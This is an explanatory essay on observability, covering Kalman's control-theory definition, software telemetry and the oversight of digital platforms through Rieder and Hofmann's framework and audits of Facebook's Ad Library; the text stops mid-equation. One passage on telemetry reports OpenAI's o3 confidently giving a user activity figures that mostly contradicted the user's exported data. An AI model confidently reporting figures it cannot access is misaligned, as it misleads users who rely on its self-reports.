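# Observability as a governance concept for digital platforms and AI

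## What observability means in engineering and in oversight

In technology governance, observability means the conditions under which people outside a system can observe it and draw their own conclusions. The systems are mostly digital platforms, such as search engines, social networks and video sites, and more recently AI products and the companies behind them. The people outside, or external overseers, include regulators, auditors, academics, journalists and civil society groups. *Towards platform observability* (Rieder and Hofmann, 2020) gave the idea its best-known form for platforms, and European Union law has since moved considerably in the same direction.

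Observability concerns what must be in place before an outsider can know what a platform or an AI system is doing. Suppose a regulator wants to find out whether a video site recommends self-harm videos to teenagers. The operator can publish a list of the signals its ranking system uses, but even an accurate list does not show what appeared on teenagers' screens last week. To find that out, the regulator needs records of the recommendations or a lawful way to collect them, people who can analyse them, and enough time to see whether a pattern holds.

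Engineers had been using the word "observability" in a much more exact sense since about 1960. Their definition shows how a long series of perfectly accurate measurements can leave a question permanently unanswered.

### Recovering a hidden state from measurements

The engineering sense comes from the engineer Rudolf Kalman's work in control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and industrial processes. His 1960 paper, *On the General Theory of Control Systems*, defines the *state* of a system as the smallest set of numbers needed at a given moment to predict its later behaviour. The *outputs* are the quantities that someone can measure directly, such as a car's speed on the speedometer. A system is observable if a finite series of output measurements is enough to recover the state. *Observability*, a plain-language entry from the engineers' professional body IEEE, describes such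 a system as one where no information about the state stays "permanently hidden from an external observer".

Kalman defined observability for one quantity at a time, such as position alone or the sum of position and velocity. A quantity is observable if the measurements determine its exact value, whatever state the system is in. The system is "completely observable" only when every such quantity is observable, so some quantities in a system can be observable while others are not.

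For a system that moves in discrete steps, two equations are enough to state the test:

$$
x(t+1)=A\,x(t), \qquad y(t)=C\,x(t)
$$

Here $x$ is the list of $n$ state variables, the matrix $A$ carries the state forward by one step, and the matrix $C$ picks out what the sensors read, which is $y$. (If someone is also steering the system, an observer who knows the steering inputs can subtract their effect.) Substituting the first equation into the second gives $y(0)=Cx(0)$, then $y(1)=CAx(0)$, then $y(2)=CA^2x(0)$, and so on. Every reading is an equation about the same unknown starting state $x(0)$. Stacking the first $n$ of them produces the observability matrix:

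$$
\mathcal{O}=\begin{pmatrix} C\\ CA\\ \vdots\\ CA^{n-1}\end{pmatrix}
$$

The system is observable exactly when $\mathcal{O}$ has rank $n$, meaning that the readings supply $n$ independent equations for the $n$ unknowns. Kalman stated the condition as the linear independence of a set of vectors. Lall gives the rank version in *Observability and state estimation*, a Stanford lecture, and explains that readings after the first $n$ steps add no independent equations because every higher power of $A$ is a linear combination of the powers already used in $\mathcal{O}$.

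Take a car on a straight road at constant speed, with one reading per second. Its state has two parts, position and velocity. Each second the position grows by the velocity and the velocity stays the same:

$$
A=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}
$$

Suppose first that the sensor measures position, so $C=(1\;\;0)$. Then $CA=(1\;\;1)$, and

$$
\mathcal{O}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\1&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{rank } 2.
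$$

An observer who measures only a car's position can also work out its speed. If the readings are 10 metres and, one second later, 13 metres, the car started at 10 metres and moves at 3 metres per second.

Now replace the position sensor with a speedometer, so $C=(0\;\;1)$. Then $CA=(0\;\;1)$ again, and

$$
\mathcal{O}=\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{rank } 1.
$$

The speedometer reads 3, 3, 3, and would read the same for a car five kilometres further on. A thousand more readings would only repeat the one equation the observer already has. Yadav, in *Output feedback control, Observability and observer design*, reaches the same two conclusions for a continuous-time version of the problem, and adds that a poor choice of sensors alone can make a system unobservable. Lall's lecture states that if a system is unobservable, no processing of the recorded signals, however clever,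 will recover the missing part of the state. The observer needs a different sensor or independent knowledge of where the car started.

The timing of measurements can matter as much as their content. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare, a sensor records the position of an oscillating particle at regular intervals. If the interval is a whole number of half-periods, each reading shows either the starting position or its mirror image, and the readings contain no information about the particle's velocity. Noise makes observability a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. More readings narrow the estimate, but Lall shows that if a system's motion dies away over time, even an endless noisy record leaves some error about the starting state, because later readings contain less and less information about it.

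All of these calculations assume that the observer already knows $A$ and $C$, and therefore how the machine works. Kalman (1963), in *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems*, considered the harder case in which the observer must infer this solely from a record of how outputs respond to inputs. His main result was that such a record identifies only the part of the system that inputs can influence and that also affects the outputs. Many different machines can share that part and differ in everything else. Kalman's example was a circuit with a coil and a capacitor in matched proportions. Starting from rest, it responds to any applied voltage as a plain resistor would, so nobody measuring at the terminals can detect the magnetic flux building up in the coil or the charge building up in the capacitor. Gilbert (1963) made the general point that an unobservable system has modes of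 behaviour that nobody can ascertain from the available outputs.

### Logs, traces and metrics

Software engineers use the word more loosely. OpenTelemetry, a project that maintains common formats for the records running programs emit, defines observability as the ability to understand a system's internal state by examining its outputs. The wording is close to Kalman's, but software engineers don't test for observability by computing a rank. The working test in OpenTelemetry's *Observability Primer* is whether developers can troubleshoot a problem with the information they already have, without adding more measuring code. An alarm that sounds when a server stops answering covers a failure that somebody foresaw, whereas observability is meant to help with "unknown unknowns", the questions that no one thought of when they wrote the program.

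Observability relies on telemetry, which comes in three forms. Logs are structured records of single events, such as a request timing out or a content filter blocking a reply. Metrics are measurements of the system as a whole, such as the typical delay before an answer, the cost per request or the share of answers that users rate as bad. A trace follows one request through the system from beginning to end and consists of spans, each recording one unit of work.

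Asimov's Addendum's *OpenAI's Telemetry* (2025), a post on AI oversight, gives an example trace of a chatbot request. The trace was made with Claude Sonnet 4 to illustrate the format and is not a real company's production log. A user asks for the week's developments in quantum computing, and the system breaks the question into two web searches. Each call to the search engine has its own span, with a label like "bing-api-call". The system then removes duplicate sources, decides which of the rest to prioritise, and prepares an answer with citations. Further entries hold statistics about the search, and all the spans and entries belong to a single trace.

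Now suppose that the answer cites a worthless page. An engineer with the trace can work backwards to look for the cause. The search engine may have returned nothing better, the ranking step may have put better pages too low, or the model may have had good sources and misreported them. A retrieval log, which records an identifier, a score and a rank for each page, helps to distinguish these cases. Nobody had to predict this particular complaint, but somebody had to decide beforehand to record scores and ranks. Without those records, the engineer, like the driver with only a speedometer, would lack the information needed to diagnose the fault.

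Common formats for AI telemetry are still in draft. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* specify a span for each call to a generative model, named after the operation and the model requested. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* add types for software agents, including spans for invoking an agent and executing a tool. If companies adopt such formats, records from different systems become easier to compare, which is partly why Asimov's Addendum calls for regulators to receive telemetry.

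For now telemetry serves the people who run the system. The post describes how its author, an ordinary user, tried to get some of it by asking OpenAI's o3 model for a profile of their own ChatGPT activity. The model confidently gave session lengths, daily habits and the share of messages that asked for a rewrite. The user then exported the account's data and calculated the figures independently. The model had reported 24 active days, but the export showed 29. Most of the other figures the user calculated differed too, and the user thought it unlikely that the model had access to the telemetry at all. The export exposed the errors, but it contained only the raw conversations, images and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, not anything OpenAI had computed from them. One user's test is a small piece of evidence, but it separates three things that are easy to confuse: a system's description of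 itself, the raw record, and the measurements the operator makes from that record.

### Transparency, explainability, auditability and accountability

Debates about platforms and AI use four other terms for roughly the same idea as observability, often interchangeably. *Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) distinguishes three of them. Transparency is the availability of information about a system's design, data, decision-making and context of use. Explainability concerns whether people can understand how the system works and reaches its decisions. Auditability is the capacity of a system, and of the processes that build and maintain it, to be systematically and independently evaluated against a pre-existing standard.

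On the video site, publishing a list of ranking signals is a form of transparency. A note beside a video that reads "you watched three similar clips" is an attempt at explainability. The site is auditable if it keeps the documents, data and logs that an independent examiner would need to check it against a rule, such as one on the protection of minors. None of the three guarantees the others. Viewers may not understand the list of signals even if it is complete, and an auditor may be able to show that a system breaks a rule when nobody can explain why it does so.

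Much also depends on who carries out the audit. Verma and colleagues distinguish internal audits, by a company's own team, from external ones by independent auditors, researchers, public bodies or civil society groups. Internal auditors can look at source code and training data while a product is still under development. But outsiders tend not to regard their work as independent, and companies rarely share the results. In the best-known external audit, the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, software that the US justice system used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, and found bias against defendants of colour.

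Accountability is different because it describes a relation between people or institutions, not a property of a system. Mark Bovens, whose 2007 analysis Rieder and Hofmann rely on, treats it as a relation between an actor and a forum, such as a court, parliament or regulator, that can question the actor and judge what it has done. Transparency falls short of accountability in this account because it "does not necessarily involve scrutiny by a specific forum". A company can publish extensive information even when nobody has the standing to demand answers about it.

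In governance, observability is a step between disclosure and judgement. Rieder and Hofmann contrast it with transparency, which is nominally a state that either exists or does not, whereas observability directs attention to the conditions for the practice of observing. It is also broader than auditability, because an auditor needs a standard to start from, and overseers of a platform often do not yet know what is happening on it, let alone which standard applies. However, good conditions for observation do not give anyone the power to judge. Judgement still requires a forum that uses what the observers find.

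### Where the engineering and governance senses part

Rieder and Hofmann take the word "observability" from research on organisational transparency, where they note that it is in regular use, and adapt it to platforms. They do not derive it from Kalman's work in control theory. No one has a matrix $A$ for a social network, and the rank test does not carry over. The comparison with control theory is still useful, because control engineers can take for granted several things that an external overseer cannot.

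Engineering and oversight differ in who the observer is. In control engineering, the observer is typically an algorithm inside the machine that estimates the state so that a controller can act on it, and the engineers who design it know the equations. In software, the observers are the company's own staff, who have access to the code. An external overseer has neither, and so is more like a person at the terminals of Kalman's circuit, who sees responses to inputs and has to remember that different internal mechanisms could produce the same responses.

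Control engineers also choose what to measure. Hogg (2025) tells students in *Advanced Control Systems* that the output "represents what the designer chooses to measure". An engineer who computes a rank of 1 can fit a position sensor, but an overseer who finds that the available data cannot answer the question has to persuade the operator, invoke a law or get the data another way. Rieder and Hofmann give the example of YouTube's application programming interface (API), through which software can request data. It gave researchers the videos "related" to a given video but left out the personalised recommendations that also appear beside it. No number of queries to that interface could teach a researcher anything about personalisation, for much the same reason that a speedometer cannot show position.

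The most important difference for oversight, though, is that companies have reasons to care about what observers conclude, whereas a car does not change its speed because someone is timing it. Companies can choose flattering measures, make what they release look better than it is, or change the conduct that the measures track. A regulator may want that last response. The sociologists August and Osrecki, whom Rieder and Hofmann quote, found that transparency practices "do not simply make organizations observable, but actively change them". In each case, the company partly controls the link between what happens inside it and what observers see, a link that the matrix $C$ holds fixed in Kalman's equations. An overseer therefore has reason to want a second source of data that the company does not supply. Rieder and Hofmann suggest scraping, the automatic collection of data from the pages that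 ordinary users see, as a way to check the data that comes through the company's own channels.

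## From opening the black box to platform observability, 2012 to 2020

In the 2010s, the standard proposal for dealing with powerful algorithms was to "open the black box" by obliging companies to disclose how their systems reach decisions, so that the public or a regulator could judge them. During the same period, researchers in management, sociology, anthropology and media studies were finding reasons why this might not work as hoped. Disclosure must make the system visible, the people who look must understand what they see, and those who understand must be able to act on it. Each of these steps can fail, and Rieder and Hofmann's 2020 argument starts from those failures.

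### The factory curtain

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) reports one of the few controlled measurements of how being watched affects people. Bernstein studied a plant in southern China, then the second-largest mobile phone factory in the world, whose managers had worked hard to make everything visible. The production floors were football fields long with clear sight lines, hat colours marked each person's job, and a whiteboard at each line showed its hourly output. Bernstein placed three students on the lines as ordinary workers, and only three senior managers knew who they were.

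The students' new colleagues taught them two ways of doing the same job. One task was to fit protective covers with bar-code stickers onto circuit boards. Officially, workers were supposed to fit them one at a time and then take every board out of its rack again for scanning. The workers had their own method of scanning the stickers while they were still on the roll, which one student estimated was at least four times faster. When a manager or customer came into view, workers switched to the official method. The open floor made this easier because they could spot a manager's hat from far away. One student also noticed that the worker who supplied the hourly figures always wrote down 240 devices without looking at the computer's count.

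The workers earned a flat rate, so the shortcuts brought them no extra pay. They hid the shortcuts because explaining an improvement to management took time and required data they did not have.

Bernstein returned ten months later for an experiment. The original plan was to make some lines more visible, but a worker remarked that the line would get far more done behind a curtain, and Bernstein tried that instead. About sixteen lines were making data cards in two shifts, which gives 32 combinations of line and shift. Bernstein picked two lines at random (four combinations), had curtains hung around them for five months, and compared them with the other 28. Average output, in defect-free devices per hour, changed as follows:

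| | Before the curtains | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curtained lines | 216.0 | 240.0 | +24.0 |
| Open lines | 219.1 | 218.2 | −0.9 |

The estimated effect is the difference between the two changes, $24.0-(-0.9)=24.9$ devices an hour, or about 11.5 per cent of the curtained lines' earlier output. Bernstein puts the gain at as much as 10–15 per cent. The paper's statistical models that allow for lasting differences between individual lines give smaller estimates of 14.5 to 16.7 devices an hour, or roughly 7 to 8 per cent.

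The experiment used only two curtained lines in one factory, which is a small sample. Workers might also have tried harder merely because someone was studying them. Output rose on the night shift too, even though those workers believed the curtains were there for something the day shift was doing, which is some evidence against this explanation. But the crews swapped shifts about once a month, which weakens that evidence.

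Computers still counted every device made behind the curtain, so managers knew the output hour by hour and lost only the view of people's hands. The experiment therefore compares two ways of observing the same work, and results were better under the less intrusive one.

The phone factory findings do not justify shielding platforms from observation, because the assembly workers were hiding harmless shortcuts from their bosses, whereas a company that hides its conduct from a regulator may be hiding harm. The mechanism still applies to platforms, since people who know when and from where others are watching can prepare something for them to see. It also matters who receives the information. *Effects of Transparent Performance Data on Employee Performance* (Li and Bernstein, 2022) reports a later experiment at a service organisation, in which employees were shown performance data on their own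 work group that only supervisors had seen before. Their non-productive time fell by 11 per cent relative to a control group, but much of the saved time went to whatever else was most convenient, and not strictly to work that brought in revenue.

Scrutiny can also do damage when nobody is hiding anything. Nguyen, in *Transparency is Surveillance*, points out that experts who must justify themselves to the public may stop acting on reasons that only another expert would understand, and so give up the judgement that made them worth consulting. A platform moderator, for example, might recognise a veiled threat but leave it up because no published rule covers it.

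### Three kinds of opacity and no single algorithm

*How the machine thinks* (Burrell, 2016) explains why outsiders may not understand a company's system even when the company discloses everything about it. It distinguishes three forms of opacity in systems such as spam filters, credit scoring and search engines. The first is deliberate secrecy by a company or state. The second is technical illiteracy, since most people cannot read code. The third comes from machine learning itself, which optimises over so many variables at once that its workings do not match the way people reason, including people who can read the code.

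A law can force disclosure and so deal with secrecy, and training or hired experts can deal with illiteracy. Neither removes the third kind of opacity, as a spam filter shows. Users label emails as spam or not spam, and the filter learns a weight for each word from those labels. In a simple version, it adds up the weights of the words in a new message and blocks the message if the total passes a threshold:

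$$
\text{score}=\sum_i w_i x_i
$$

Here $x_i$ is 1 if word $i$ appears in the message and 0 otherwise, and $w_i$ is the word's weight. Suppose "free" has a weight of 0.9, "invoice" 0.4 and "Tuesday" −0.5, and the threshold is 0.7. A message with "free" and "Tuesday" scores 0.4 and gets through. Adding "invoice" raises the score to 0.8, so the filter blocks the message. But "invoice" is not what makes a message spam, because a message with only "invoice" and "Tuesday" scores −0.1.

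An inspector can follow the arithmetic of a spam filter that weighs three words. When the filter weighs tens of thousands of words, and the weights shift as users label more mail, even a complete, accurate printout of the weights explains very little. Rieder and Hofmann use spam filtering to make the same point about disclosure laws. Most platform models are much more complicated than a weighted sum.

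Before anyone can inspect an algorithm, they have to find it, which can be difficult. In *Algorithms as culture*, the anthropologist Nick Seaver (2017) drew on fieldwork on a recommender system, software that picks items a user might like. He reported that even in small companies, staff could struggle to explain where exactly "the algorithm" was. Carrigan (2019), in *The social ontology of algorithms and the importance of ethnographic technique*, takes from Seaver's article that social scientists who write about algorithms are often writing about larger processes that contain an algorithm, such as a search engine or a predictive policing system.

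People are part of the larger process. Seaver's *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* (2018) describes programmers who keep adjusting music recommendation systems that promoters may call autonomous, and who often credit the systems' success to their own feeling for music. An inspector who obtained only the code would not see the people who keep changing it.

Seaver proposes studying these systems ethnographically, with methods that do not depend on isolating one algorithm or getting official access. These methods suit questions about how a company works and what its engineers think they are doing. They are poorly suited to other questions, such as how many teenagers received a particular video last week, which a regulator could not find out by interviewing engineers.

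### Seeing without knowing

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) makes the fullest case against transparency. It traces the ideal back to the Enlightenment and sets out ten limits to it. The paper is theoretical and argues from history and examples without measuring anything, so each limit needs to be tested separately, and some hold up much better than others.

One limit of transparency is that it can be disconnected from power. Publicity works by shame, which affects only those who are vulnerable to exposure. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far outlasted the calls for openness about their business. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) argue similarly in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without an audience able and willing to criticise it. Both points seem right, but they count equally against every other way of informing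 the public, including observability. The remedy is to add an audience with skills and powers, to whom disclosure would still be useful.

A related limit of transparency is that it often leaves individuals to find the information, interpret it and compare services, as though they were shoppers in a market with perfect information. Users often scroll past a platform's terms and conditions, so they may not do this work. This objection is weaker when the readers are full-time researchers or regulators.

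Organisations can also use disclosure to conceal information. Ananny and Crawford give the example of one that has to share its records and prints them all out, so that investigators must search hundreds of reams of paper for anything incriminating. This tactic is much less effective when records are searchable and machine-readable, though a company can still fill a database with fields that nobody needs.

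There is better support for the claim that seeing a system is not the same as understanding it. When Google's photo app labelled pictures of Black people as "gorillas", many presumed that the training data had contained too few Black faces, but the same system had earlier mistaken people of all races for dogs. According to Ananny and Crawford, engineers with complete access to such systems could not say precisely where the problem arose. Yet anyone who saw the labels could tell that the system had failed.

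The limit that applies most directly to platforms is time. Even the full source code, training data and test data of a system that keeps learning would show only how it worked at one moment. Some important information also disappears before it can be disclosed. A program might compute a value that stands in for a person's race, use it, and erase it from memory, leaving no document to obtain through a freedom-of-information request. Rieder and Hofmann accept that one-off audits remain viable for more restricted systems. For example, a single inspection is reasonable for a formula that stays the same for years.

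Ananny and Crawford grant that seeing a system's inner workings can give real insight and prompt further investigation. They propose looking *across* a system as well as inside it, at how code, data, institutions and people affect one another. They say little about what an overseer would need in order to do this.

### Why reading YouTube's code would answer little

YouTube's recommender makes these objections concrete. Rieder and Hofmann describe it from a 2016 paper by Paul Covington and colleagues. It uses two separate deep-learning models, each of which learns from the behaviour of users. The first, for "candidate generation", picks a few hundred videos out of the whole collection. The second, for "ranking", selects from those few hundred and puts them in order. In simplified notation, for a user $u$ at time $t$:

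$$
C_t(u)=\text{the few hundred videos } v \text{ with the highest } f_t(u,v)
$$

$$
R_t(u)=\text{the top videos in } C_t(u)\text{, ordered by } g_t(u,v)
$$

The functions $f_t$ and $g_t$ are the two models, and $R_t(u)$ is what the user is offered.

By reading the code on a single visit, the regulator who wants to know whether the site recommends self-harm videos to teenagers would learn the general form of $f$ and $g$, and perhaps the kinds of signals that go into them. But the code does not contain the numbers inside the models, which come from the activity of an enormous number of users. It also does not contain the viewing histories that make one teenager's $R_t(u)$ different from another's, or the videos that people uploaded that morning.

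Even a perfect copy of the models, the histories and the videos would describe the system only at the moment the copy was made. The subscript $t$ is there because the models change as users react to recommendations, uploaders adapt to what does well, and engineers intervene. The cause of a result can also lie in several places. A helpful video about recovery might be missing from the list because the first model never picked it, the second ranked it too low, or a moderator had removed it.

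The regulator first needs a large sample of $R_t(u)$, showing what the site offered to many teenagers over many weeks. The code becomes more useful after that. If the sample shows that recovery videos almost never appear, an inspector can check the code for a rule that excludes them, which is much easier than investigating "the algorithm" in general.

A later case supports this. Some years after Rieder and Hofmann wrote, the social network X published the code of its ranking system. In *Outside the Black Box*, a legal analysis of platform regulation, Leerssen concludes that the release answered some basic questions about the system's architecture but mostly confirmed that X used well-known methods. Leerssen quotes the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who thought it wasn't "that revealing".

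### From a state to a practice

By 2020 lawmakers were already writing disclosure into law. A 2019 European regulation on platforms' dealings with business customers relied mainly on transparency, and Germany's new State Media Treaty required platforms to disclose their criteria for ranking, recommendation and personalisation in an easily perceivable form. Rieder and Hofmann saw a wide gap between such lists and systems like YouTube's.

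The first half of their argument is about disclosure. Making something visible always involves deciding what to expose, to whom, in what form and with what interpretation, and whoever decides shapes what others come to know. Accurate information therefore does not give direct access to reality. It can coexist with "window dressing", in which an organisation's official reports diverge from its informal practices, much as the whiteboard diverged from the work in Bernstein's factory.

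Rieder and Hofmann distinguish a platform's *conduct*, the policies and design decisions of its operator, from its *behaviour*, which also includes what users and content providers do and how the models respond to them. An operator can disclose its conduct but cannot fully disclose the platform's behaviour, because it neither controls the outcomes completely nor knows everything that happens on its service. A rule that obliges a company to explain itself may therefore require knowledge that the company does not have.

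A lawyer can quickly establish whether a platform's ranking criteria are public, but whether anyone can find out how the platform affects public debate depends on who is looking, what data they can get, for how long, and with what training and funding. This is why the contrast between a state and a practice matters to Rieder and Hofmann, who turn these conditions into three principles.

The first is to widen the range of questions. Research on algorithms had concentrated on fairness and bias, which matter, but an unbiased system can still collect data that nobody should collect. A society that wants to be able to refuse a technology altogether, such as face recognition or the micro-targeting of voters, needs evidence of its harm. It also needs evidence of how Airbnb affects housing and how Amazon affects shops. Rieder and Hofmann complain that companies withhold the data for such studies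 and then cite the lack of studies as evidence of no harm.

They propose judging what observers find against the *public interest*, a term with a long record in media regulation. It covers both substance, such as free expression, diversity of opinion and good journalism, and procedure, such as inclusiveness and a right to redress. They concede that the term is vague, but consider this partly an advantage because platforms differ so much. An auditor can test a system against a fixed standard and report a pass or a fail. The public interest instead gives observers a basis for debating the evidence, and two honest observers with the same data may still disagree about it.

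The second principle is to observe platforms over time. Volunteers at the TOSBack project, for example, used browser plugins to track changes in platforms' terms of service as they happened, without waiting for a complaint. Rieder and Hofmann want equally continuous observation of what platforms show people and how people respond, which requires access to data.

### Four routes to the data

Rieder and Hofmann describe four practical ways for outsiders to get data from a platform. Each has a different weakness, and the main question for all of them is who controls the terms of access.

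Under a *data access agreement*, a company shares data with chosen researchers, journalists or civil society groups, as Facebook did through the initiative Social Science One. These agreements can cover information available nowhere else. But unless a law governs the agreement, the company decides the topics, coverage and level of detail, and can end the arrangement at any time.

An *accountability interface* is a database or programming interface built for outside inspection, such as Facebook's library of advertisements. Anyone with access can use it to investigate their own questions, including ones the company did not anticipate or would not welcome. The most instructive example is Germany's petrol market, where the competition authority requires stations to report their prices in real time and passes the data on to the public through websites and independent apps. Anyone can see the prices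 and how they change, even though stations do not have to explain how they set them. Unlike people's posts, though, prices are simple numbers that raise no privacy concerns.

A *developer API* exists so that other companies can build products on a platform, but researchers have used it too. Twitter's interface offered a random sample of all tweets in real time, so researchers could follow overall trends without vast computing power. In Germany, David Kriesel used the national railway's timetable interface to analyse delays and challenge the official punctuality figures. But platforms restricted these interfaces sharply after the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained Facebook users' data. Even before that, the interfaces revealed little about personalisation, because their designers had no reason to reproduce what an individual user sees.

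*Scraping* collects data directly from web pages, sometimes with the help of volunteers who install a browser plugin that records what appears on their screens. It captures personalisation and requires no active cooperation from the company. Regulators use it too: the French broadcasting authority studied YouTube's recommendations through the accounts of 39 employees and four invented users. Such samples can be small and unrepresentative. Website owners can also block scrapers or threaten legal action.

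In control theory terms, each route is a different sensor, and no single one makes the whole state observable. An agreement may expose internal records but not what users see on screen, while scraping does the reverse, so the routes are most useful together.

All four raise privacy problems, and Rieder and Hofmann expect that in some cases the right balance will mean less access. Besides anonymised and aggregate data, they suggest a "sandbox", in which researchers send their code to the platform's servers and receive only the results, so personal data never leave the servers. This would protect users but make researchers more dependent on the company's machines.

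### Who does the observing

The third principle concerns who observes platforms. Platforms already analyse their data intensively, but for operational reasons. YouTube lets creators find out which thumbnail attracts more viewers, but it has much less reason to help anyone find out how the competition for thumbnails affects the news. Rieder and Hofmann want outsiders such as computer scientists, ethnographers, journalists, campaigners and regulators to study such effects, each with their own methods. One of their examples concerns COMPAS, the software for predicting reoffending that ProPublica had examined. The journalists Karen Hao and Jonathan Stray built a simplified model of it that readers could adjust to discover for themselves how hard it is to make such judgements fair.

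Observing platforms takes money and staff. Rieder and Hofmann find even the data-collection projects they admire short-lived, experimental and "somewhat amateurish". A doctoral student's scraper stops working when the website changes or the student graduates, which ends the record of the platform's behaviour. Rieder and Hofmann therefore propose centres of expertise that would build skills and mediate between those who hold data and those who need it. They also think regulators should develop their own capacity to observe platforms.

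The most ambitious version is a European Platform Observatory with a public interest mandate, adequate funding and strong regulatory backing. The European Commission already ran an Observatory on the Online Platform Economy, of which both authors were members, and was planning another for digital media, but these observatories had narrow mandates and no regulatory authority. The proposal takes up only a few lines and leaves open what powers the new body would have, who would appoint its staff and whether it could compel companies to produce data. The power to compel data matters most, because without it the observatory would depend on the goodwill of the companies it observed.

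Rieder and Hofmann insist that observability complements regulation and does not replace it. They had good reason to be explicit, because industry groups have long offered transparency as a way to avoid binding rules, arguing that once the facts are published, the market or public opinion will correct bad conduct. In their view, outsiders need the law to secure access that platforms could otherwise revoke at any time, and lawmakers need outsiders to document platforms' conduct before they can write or enforce sensible rules about it.

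### Whether observability differs from transparency

A sceptic might reply that observability is transparency done properly, under a new name. "Towards platform observability" comes close to this view, noting that writers often use the two words as synonyms and disclaiming any radical departure.

Usage elsewhere does not support Rieder and Hofmann's terms, which come close to reversing Bernstein's. Bernstein defines transparency as *accurate* observability, so the factory with its open floor was easy to observe but had little transparency. Under this definition, being in view is enough for observability but not for transparency.

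Leerssen compares "transparency" and "observability" as metaphors and rejects one of the claims made for the newer term. Transparency is a property of a material, like glass, whereas observability suggests someone looking from a particular point of view. This supports Rieder and Hofmann. But they also want the word to draw attention to how disclosure is *mediated*, that is, shaped by whatever stands between the observer and the thing observed. Leerssen thinks "transparency" does this better, because it implies looking through a medium such as glass, which can tint, bend or distort, while "observability" suggests no medium at all.

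Leerssen adds an argument for the word "observability" that Rieder and Hofmann had not made. Transparency suggests seeing through a surface to what is behind it, so the metaphor directs attention to the contents of the box. An observer can also look around, under or across a thing. For a recommender, that means also looking at the inputs, the outputs, the people who use the system and the people who intervene in it. This wider view helps the regulator with the question about self-harm videos.

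However, the distinction between transparency and observability cannot rest on a metaphor alone, because the word "transparency" has always been more flexible than its critics acknowledge. By 2006, David Heald, a scholar of public sector accounting on whom Ananny and Crawford draw, had distinguished transparency in periodic reports from transparency in real time, and openness about outcomes from openness about procedures. An advocate of real-time transparency about outcomes would want much of what Rieder and Hofmann want.

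Leerssen's comparison makes the difference clearer by treating the two ideas as programmes for legislation. Under algorithmic transparency, companies disclose an algorithm's parameters and reasons in periodic reports and statements, largely for the benefit of users and market actors. Under observability, they provide continuous access to data about outcomes and use, through databases and APIs, for regulators, researchers, journalists and the wider public. A company can meet transparency requirements by answering questions fixed in advance by law, but observability requires it to let other people choose the questions. This difference justifies a separate word, even if "observability" is not ideal. It also gave lawmakers something definite to draft, and the European Union's Digital Services Act contains rules of both kinds.

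### The worry about gaming

Companies often object that outsiders who understand a system will manipulate it. Spammers would adjust their emails to the filter, and publishers of junk their pages to the search ranking. Rieder and Hofmann accept that if platforms were better understood, some users would try to game them and the owners would react too. They answer that the struggle over what counts as acceptable behaviour is already going on, and that it would be better to have it in the open. They cite Malte Ziewitz's research on search engine optimisation, the trade of getting websites to rank higher, which found that no fixed line separates legitimate adjustment from cheating. People have to work out the difference in practice, and at present the platform mostly decides alone.

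This reply gives a reason to think that arguments about gaming would improve, but no reason to think there would be less gaming. A stronger answer is that observability puts outcomes before formulas, and so often asks for information that is harder to exploit. A spammer who has a spam filter's weights can add "Tuesday" to every message. Last month's figures on how much legitimate mail the filter wrongly blocked are of little use to a spammer but very useful to an overseer. Some outcome data would still help manipulators, such as a live feed of which borderline posts slip past moderation, and it makes sense to restrict such data to vetted researchers or delay its publication. Continuous observation also helps to catch manipulation, because a sudden change in what a platform recommends will show up in a long record but not in a single inspection.

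A company that games its overseers is harder to deal with. The workers in Bernstein's factory could stage a performance because they saw the managers coming. An inspection on an agreed date, or an interface whose contents the platform selects, gives a platform the same chance to prepare. Data collection that the company cannot easily distinguish from ordinary use gives it less chance. The factory's managers could also rely on the computer's count of finished devices, which did not depend on what anyone wrote on the whiteboard. Platform overseers have no equally simple count for harm to teenagers or to public debate, and if they settle on one measure, the company has an incentive to improve that measure and neglect the rest.

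## Company data programmes and independent collection, 2018 to 2024

Between 2018 and 2024, outsiders could get data about social media by using what a company chose to offer or by collecting it without the company's help, usually through volunteers. Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, ran the largest company programmes and was the subject of most independent ones. Company and independent data often covered the same ads and news feeds, so each can be used to partly check the other.

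### The Ad Library and the ads missing from it

Facebook opened its Ad Library, a public archive of advertisements, in May 2018. For each political or issue ad, the archive shows the ad itself, who paid for it, roughly how much they spent, how many people saw it and a breakdown of that audience. As *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting* (2024) explains, other ads appear only while they are running and without these details. Even for political ads, targeting information covers the advertiser's ads as a group. A reader might learn that one of two ads went to people interested in public radio and the other to fans of a reality show, but not which ad went to which audience.

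An ad enters the permanent archive only if the advertiser or Facebook classifies it as political. Advertisers are supposed to declare political ads, and Facebook looks for undeclared ones. A political ad that neither identifies runs like any commercial ad and disappears from the library when it ends. An overseer therefore needs to see ads outside the archive to find out how complete it is.

In *Facebook Ads Monitor* (2020), Silva and colleagues collected ads from volunteers during Brazil's 2018 election. Among 38,110 ads, their software identified 835 political ads, about 2.2 per cent, that the advertiser had not declared to Facebook as political. Some of these even carried the disclaimer required by Brazilian election law. In *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), Matias and colleagues tested for the opposite error by trying to place 238 ads unrelated to an election,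 including some for Veterans Day events and national parks. Facebook wrongly prohibited ten. Google prohibited none, but the study could not show whether Google was more accurate or just enforced its policy less.

Le Pochat, Edelson and colleagues conducted the largest audit, *An Audit of Facebook's Political Ad Policy Enforcement* (2022). Facebook's official interface for automated queries returned only ads already known to be political, so it could not be used to find political ads that Facebook had missed. The researchers instead scraped the library's public website, aiming to visit each advertiser's page every 24 hours, before its expired ads disappeared. Between July 2020 and February 2021 they gathered 33.8 million ads from 215,030 pages.

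Most political advertisers declared their ads. The audit concentrated on the undeclared ads, where Facebook had to decide for itself. Within 14 days of an ad's first appearance, Facebook had correctly flagged an estimated 32,487 ads as political and wrongly flagged 40,191, and had missed 116,963. Two standard measures summarise this performance. Precision is the share of flagged ads that were really political, and recall is the share of the political ads that Facebook flagged:

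$$
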